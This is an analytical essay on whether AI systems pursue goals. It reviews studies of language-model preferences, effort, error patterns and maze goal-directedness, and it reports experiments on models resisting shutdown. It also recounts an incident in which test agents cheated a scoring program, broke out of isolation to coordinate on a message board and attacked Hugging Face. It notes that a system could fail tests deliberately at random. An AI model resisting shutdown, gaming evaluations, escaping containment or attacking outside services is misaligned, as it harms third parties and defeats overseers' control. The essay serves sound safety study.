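A robot that switches off at once scores as high as one that cleans and stays on, so the measure doesn't treat avoiding shutdown as a sign of having goals. A robot that cleans the room and then switches off scores zero, although many owners would want exactly that. No way of assigning rewards to the three states makes this policy the best one, because a robot that would rather be off than in the clean room should switch off straight away. If rewards could depend on transitions between states, the robot could be rewarded for the act of cleaning, and the policy would score above zero.

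Listing all the policies is impossible in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward function, the policy's score is p / (1 − p). They also try sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions, as a stand-in for simple goals that require looking ahead.

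In random environments with ten states, the most useful clue to whether a policy was goal-directed was how often it stayed in the same state, followed by how many exits its states had. Policies that stayed put less often and kept more exits open looked more goal-directed, and Xu and Rivera note that Turner and colleagues associate the same features with seeking power. But this agreement is weak evidence about real systems, because both papers draw reward functions at random. A policy that resembles the optimal policies for random rewards will tend to have the features that the power-seeking theorems predict. If developers tend to produce a particular kind of goal, the score would have to use that kind of goal instead of random ones.

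### Can a test avoid these choices?

In all four methods, someone has to choose the possible goals, the variables or the distribution of rewards before the test can begin. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a definition on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior choices that they call arbitrary:

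- Boundary: if a person explores a room with a stick, the stick could be part of the agent or part of the environment.
- Source of action: the method of Kenton and colleagues can find an agent with one set of causal variables and none with another.
- Goals: a reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour, so we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to say which goals are meaningful.
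- Adaptation: a fixed policy responds to its inputs, but it always responds to the same input in the same way. Whether this counts as adapting depends on which changes in behaviour we count.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they have no formal proof.

Orseau, Kenton and their colleagues, who designed the tests, had already accepted much of this. Orseau's group calls its definition of agency relative, and Kenton's group says that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame. Kenton's group also gives an example in which the frame changes the number of agents. In a common training method, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" follows its advice. An accurate model of this system can have two agents with different aims or, if it is less detailed, a single agent that wants reward. But if we modeled only the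 critic as an agent, we would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

Even if a test depends on a frame, some frames can be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which is close to Dennett's original criterion. For example, people can see whether a robot lets them switch it off, whatever frame they use, and some frames will predict this more accurately than others. Kenton and colleagues also recommend choosing variables that stand for things we are concerned about and that an experimenter knows how to measure and change. Someone worried about shutdown would therefore include the off switch.

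Prediction can't decide between frames that have given the same results so far. The two utility functions for the thermostat, one about the room and one about the switch and sensor, predict different behaviour only when someone holds a match under the sensor. For an advanced system, the first situation that reveals such a difference might be a real opportunity to take control of something, which researchers can't safely stage. MacDermott and colleagues suggest checking whether a goal still predicts the system's behaviour after researchers change its environment, and looking for the goal inside the network. They regard the second as ambitious, since methods for understanding networks from the inside are still at an early stage.

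### Models without a single maximizer

Another response is to stop modelling advanced AI as one agent. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, proposes a model called comprehensive AI services. Companies build AI systems for particular tasks and increasingly use AI to do parts of that work. If this continues, Drexler argues, AI services could eventually do any task better than people, including developing new services, without anyone building a single agent with long-term goals. A service that designs a bridge, for example, needs to know a lot about bridges, but its task ends when the design is done. Drexler also argues that a system of many such services is not equivalent to one utility-maximizing agent, even if some of its parts optimize very well.

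Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the model of AI systems as maximizers. They also criticize the assumptions that people approximately maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that an AI system should maximize the satisfaction of its user's preferences, or of its users' combined preferences if it has many. They think we can learn little from expected utility theory about how AI systems will behave, and would learn more from studying how the systems work inside or the economic and evolutionary pressures on them.

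Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit a single utility function. For example, a travel program could rank flights by price for one customer and by comfort for another, with no rule for trading one customer's comfort against the other's savings. It would have no reason to neglect one booking to improve the other, or to gather resources that would help with both. They also want systems to meet the standards of their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those standards. An assistant that helped its user commit fraud would fail to meet them, however much the user wanted the help.

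These frameworks make some risks easier to describe than others. Drexler's lets us ask what happens if people use powerful services to cause harm, or if competition leads them to combine services carelessly. The framework from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lets us ask whether a system breaks the norms of its role, or whose interests those norms leave out. Neither starts with a system that aims to avoid shutdown, so to describe a takeover by one AI we would have to explain how such a system arises. Pressure on developers to reward results over long tasks is one possible explanation.

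A collection of services might also behave like an agent even if none of its parts does. Suppose a company runs hundreds of narrow services, measures their effect on its profits, and automatically replaces the ones that do badly. If customers' habits change, the collection changes too, just as a thermostat's designers would build a different thermostat for a rewired heater. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the services and the process that replaces them could together be an agent pursuing profit, and checking each service for goals would not reveal it.

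## How closely trained models fit the idealized agent

The systems that researchers can most easily test today are large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train to follow instructions and complete tasks. Experiments on them have looked at whether a model's preferences fit together, whether its mistakes follow a pattern, how fully it pursues a goal that someone gives it, and whether it avoids shutdown or seeks access it shouldn't have. Bostrom, Shah and Grace made no forecasts about these experiments, but their arguments suggest what each of them should expect:

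| | Bostrom | Shah | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between outcomes | An agent acts on them, whatever they are | They may be consistent without guiding action | They get more consistent as systems get more capable |
| Mistakes | An agent makes them while pursuing a goal | They may serve no goal at all | Random ones get rarer as systems improve |
| Goals that a user sets | A more intelligent agent pursues them more effectively | A system may be able to reach a goal without trying to | Systems waste less of their ability |
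| Shutdown and access | An agent avoids shutdown and gains access when this serves its goal | This depends on how people trained the system | More coherent systems push harder for what they want |

### Choices between outcomes

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that language models choose between outcomes very consistently but don't work any harder for the outcomes they choose. They measured preferences with a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Utility Engineering*. Researchers ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the model must answer "A" or "B". They also ask with the order reversed, and count a model that answers "A" both times as indifferent.

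A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If the gap is 2, it should pick x about 98% of the time. To check the fit, the researchers see whether the utilities predict choices that they kept out of the fitting.

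Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models on four kinds of outcome: political policies, and saving people from various countries, people of various religions, or animals of various species. The utilities predicted the held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. Some of this accuracy may come from easy comparisons, since saving more lives is usually better than saving fewer.

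Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. Circular preferences became rarer as models got larger, and for the largest, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. They also tested whether models valued gambles as an expected-utility maximizer would. A maximizer that assigns a utility of 0.6 to $100 and −1 to $0 should assign −0.2 to an even chance of either. Larger models came closer to this standard, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of a future election.

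Another test examined whether models value situations as means to ends. Each of 20 scenarios had two starting situations and two endings, with one start more likely than the other to lead to the good ending. Larger models tended to value a starting situation according to where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that it depended on the models' knowledge of causes.

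These trends fit Grace's expectation that more capable systems will be more consistent, but they don't support her reason for it. She expects inconsistency to shrink because it causes losses, and these models lost nothing by answering inconsistently. Larger models may just be better at understanding the questions or at reproducing opinions from their training text. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble each other, and they suggest that overlapping training text explains this. Shah's examples show that a system can have a consistent ranking without having a goal.

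One result departs from the usual formal models, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens fitted its choices much better, as it often does for people. An agent that discounts this way may plan to wait for a larger reward and then change its mind when a smaller one is close, so its preferences at different times conflict.

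### How the question changes the answer

Because the model has to answer "A" or "B", the method can't show whether the model's preferences have gaps of the kind Thornley described. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings did not hold when a model could also say it was indifferent.

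Khan and colleagues also asked five leading models 180 survey questions about values, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries whose residents had taken the same surveys.

The wording of the question matters too. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reader who reran the experiment with their code got a ratio of about six to one. When he rewrote each option to state who would die as well as who would be saved, the ratio fell to 1.7 to one, though the order of the countries stayed the same. He thought the model might have been choosing which piece of news it would rather hear. Mazeika's team agreed that the models have no single utility function and added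 that letting them reason before answering brings such ratios much closer to one to one.

These models have a utility function that works well for one way of asking the question and a somewhat different one for another. This difference matters more for the argument about AI risk than the high accuracy does, because the argument depends on goals that stay the same when circumstances change.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It tests which of two violations a language model judges to be worse, for pairs drawn from seven moral principles. To count as having a single ranking, the model must judge violating the higher-ranked principle to be worse at least half the time in every pair. A model that agreed with one ranking on 20 of the 21 pairs (95%) but reversed the top and bottom principles would fail, because its preferences would be circular.

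*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concerns systems in which a person describes what she wants and a language model puts numbers on her options. If the numbers reflected a stable dollar value for each option, and the first option were worth $20 more than the second and the second $10 more than the third, the first would be worth $30 more than the third. As the title indicates, the models' judgments failed this kind of test. Because the models were judging on someone else's behalf, the failure is weaker evidence about any preferences of their own.

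### Preferences and effort

An expected-utility maximizer tries harder when more is at stake, provided that effort improves its chances. To see whether language models do this, Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. They compared each model's work for an outcome it had ranked near the top with its work for one it had ranked near the bottom. Three other language models judged each pair without seeing the outcomes.

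The experiment covered 8,400 such pairs. The researchers also made other changes to the instructions, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality:

| Change to the instructions | Share of comparisons that the changed version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal for effort, instead of none | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
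| A harmful outcome, instead of none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is no better than chance. A larger gap in utility didn't help, and models did no better work to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason first made no difference on the essays. An appeal for effort did improve the work, so the models were not already doing their best.

The models may not have believed what they were told about the sponsor. They did worse work when the outcome was harmful, which suggests that they took the sponsor's plans into account. But developers also train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and that training might have the same effect whether or not a model expects the project to happen. Zhou and Ackerman also say that they didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and that preferences might matter in other settings. In earlier work they describe, Slama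 and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

This is the clearest evidence so far for Shah's distinction between having a utility function that fits one's choices and having a goal. It also limits what we can infer from another result by Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues count these answers as decisions, but the model only has to name a painting, and Zhou and Ackerman's results show that models may not do any extra work for the outcomes they name.

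### Random and systematic errors

A system with the wrong goal should make mistakes that point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models do this by giving them the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose a drone is meant to land on a mark. If it lands 3 metres east of the mark once and 5 metres east another time, its average landing point is 4 metres off, so bias² is 16 and variance is 1. If it lands 4 metres west and then 4 metres east, bias² is 0 and variance is 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is about 6% in the first case and 100% in the second.

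The models tested were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an advanced AI should behave, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Mistakes became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but it also happened across attempts at the same question. When a model reasoned for longer than usual, it was about as accurate as on its shorter attempts, but its mistakes were more random.

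The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so size helped them learn the right target more than it helped them reach it reliably.

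Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against a strong version of Grace's view, in which systems become steadily more consistent as they improve. But there are several reasons not to find it reassuring.

- Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall, or stay high while systematic errors remain common enough to matter.
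- The tasks had correct answers, and the researchers believed that the models' training objectives fitted them. They expect systematic error to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.
- Variance can be a means to a goal. A system that wanted to fail a test without drawing attention might choose its wrong answers at random.

Averaging many attempts also reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. But some tasks let a system try again or fix its mistakes.

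They also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model produces a sequence of states, each leading to the next, and only a vanishingly small share of the systems that do this optimize a fixed objective. This argument resembles the counting arguments for scheming, and Belrose and Pope's objection to those applies here too, because training could still favour that small share.

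The results are stronger evidence about how reliably models carry out tasks than about whether they have goals, because a clumsy agent with a stable goal might fail in much the same ways as a system with no goal. Bostrom's thesis concerns agents that are good at choosing means. The results show that these models didn't yet meet that condition on hard tasks, but not what would happen if they did.

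### Goals that users set

A system may score low on a task because it lacks the skill or because it didn't use the skill it had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They tested each model on the parts of a task, calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared this with how well it actually did. Their measure of goal-directedness is 1 if the model used its skills fully and 0 if it did no better than choosing at random.

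For example, one task was to build the tallest tower from two of several blocks. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model measures single blocks accurately enough that it could average 17.5 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2.5 cm improvement and scores 0.6. In other tasks, models had to make two towers as equal as possible, sometimes while random events changed their moves and irrelevant text interrupted them.

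Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before going ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model.

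Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance. A year later, Zhou and Ackerman found that an appeal for effort also helped newer models. An agent maximizing its chance of winning the competition wouldn't have needed the appeal, because the instructions already said it was competing.

Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the instructions. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so a model that took few measurements might have been pursuing one of those goals instead. The researchers also assumed that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, and all their tests involved blocks. They tried models trained to reason at length but left them out because these often invented the results of their own actions. Such models have improved greatly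 since 2025, and the low scores may not apply to them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through small mazes towards a goal square. It made more wrong moves in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it had to collect a key to open a door, it reached the goal in all 100 attempts, so it could pursue a means to an end.

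The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. This resembles Thorstad's example of the key-collecting agent. But the model may have learned from text that keys in mazes are usually useful, in which case it was following a habit or making a bad guess, not pursuing keys for their own sake.

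Arghal and colleagues also used the network's internal activity to recover a rough map of the maze, including the model's own position and the goal's, and to recover some of its next moves. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, even where the map was wrong. This partly answers Ngo's complaint that nobody can say what maximization looks like inside a system, since a wrong move can now count as a sensible attempt based on a mistaken belief. But the goal came from the instructions, and a maze is a very simple environment.

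Both studies support Shah's point that a model's effort doesn't always match its capability. They also show that models can pursue goals that people set, which many useful products require. They provide little evidence about whether models have goals of their own that last from one task to the next.

### Shutdown

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' stated preferences show something like the goal preservation Bostrom predicts. They asked each model about futures in which one of its preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more its answers disfavored the reversal of a strong preference compared with a weak one. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

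The models' attitudes to power fit Bostrom's list less well. Mazeika and colleagues rated how much power each outcome would give an AI. Most models moderately liked power that didn't involve force, and this preference didn't grow with model size. Larger models, with some exceptions, strongly disliked power gained by force. Developers train models to avoid endorsing violence, so these answers may reflect that training more than what the models would do with real power.

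Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly in 2025. They gave models a series of questions and, partway through, told them that the next request for a question would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be difficult to remove.

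*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that someone might draw from this experiment:

1. Some current systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

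The argument for AI risk depends on the third claim, but the experiment is direct evidence only for the first. Even for the first claim, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* finds that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

A rival explanation for the resistance is that the instructions were ambiguous. The model had a set of questions to answer and a notice that it would be shut down before it could finish. If nobody told it which mattered more, avoiding the script might have been its attempt to do as it was told. Further tests could help to distinguish this from a goal:

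| Why the model avoids shutdown | If people clearly tell it that shutdown takes priority | If it has no questions left |
|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood which instruction mattered more | Allows shutdown | Allows shutdown |
| It wants to finish the questions | May still resist | Allows shutdown |
| It wants to keep running for another reason | May still resist | May still resist |

Only the second and third explanations involve an agent that avoids shutdown for the sake of a goal, and only the third involves a goal that outlasts the task. Bostrom's argument predicts both, since a model has to stay on to finish the questions. A model whose goal ends with its task could still be dangerous if the task were long and important enough. Shah could accept any of the three, since he doesn't claim that trained systems lack goals. The most informative test of Grace's view would be whether resistance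 to shutdown grows as models get more capable and more consistent, and that test would require giving every model the same clear instructions.

### Agents that left their test environment

The closest real event to the behaviour in Omohundro's chess example happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running AI agents on a test called ExploitGym. The agents were in separate environments meant to keep them apart, but they communicated on an unauthorized message board and used it to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an inquiry by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

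Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the results. About 1,200 agents used the message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 took part in the attack, and METR inferred that their motive was to understand how the scoring program worked.

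The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to achieve a narrow goal. Bostrom's argument predicts this, since information, access and allies help with many goals, including trivial ones. The agents' behavior also fits the definition of goal-directedness well, because they looked for another way to reach their goal when the scoring program blocked them. The attack doesn't show that they wanted to survive or had any goal that would have lasted beyond the test.

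People still disagree about what narrow goal the agents were pursuing. An agent that only wanted to solve the exercises would have had no use for a cheat, which suggests that these agents were pursuing the score. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators described the incident as a major warning shot. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, and that a system trying very hard to complete its task could find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator. The disagreement is over whether the agents understood "complete the task" as solving the exercises or as getting a pass. Turner's description of pursuing reward itself fits the agents' behaviour better than it fits hard-coding test answers, but an evaluation score isn't necessarily a reward that trains the system.

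The evidence about motive also has limits. It comes partly from the agents' own records, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. OpenAI controlled the investigators' access, which some readers criticized, although the report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

The incident seems to conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer tasks make errors more random, because these agents kept up a joint effort for days. They were newer than the models in that study, and a message board lets agents correct each other, which may reduce variance much as averaging does. There is also a selection effect, since people investigate attacks that succeed while thousands of confused failures go unnoticed. One incident can therefore show that sustained pursuit of an unintended goal is possible, but not how often it happens.

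In one case, an agent worked out what the others were doing, called it malicious and refused to take part. An agent pursuing only a high score would have had no reason to refuse. The refusal suggests that this agent also gave weight to how it got the score, as the legal trading program does with how it makes its profits.
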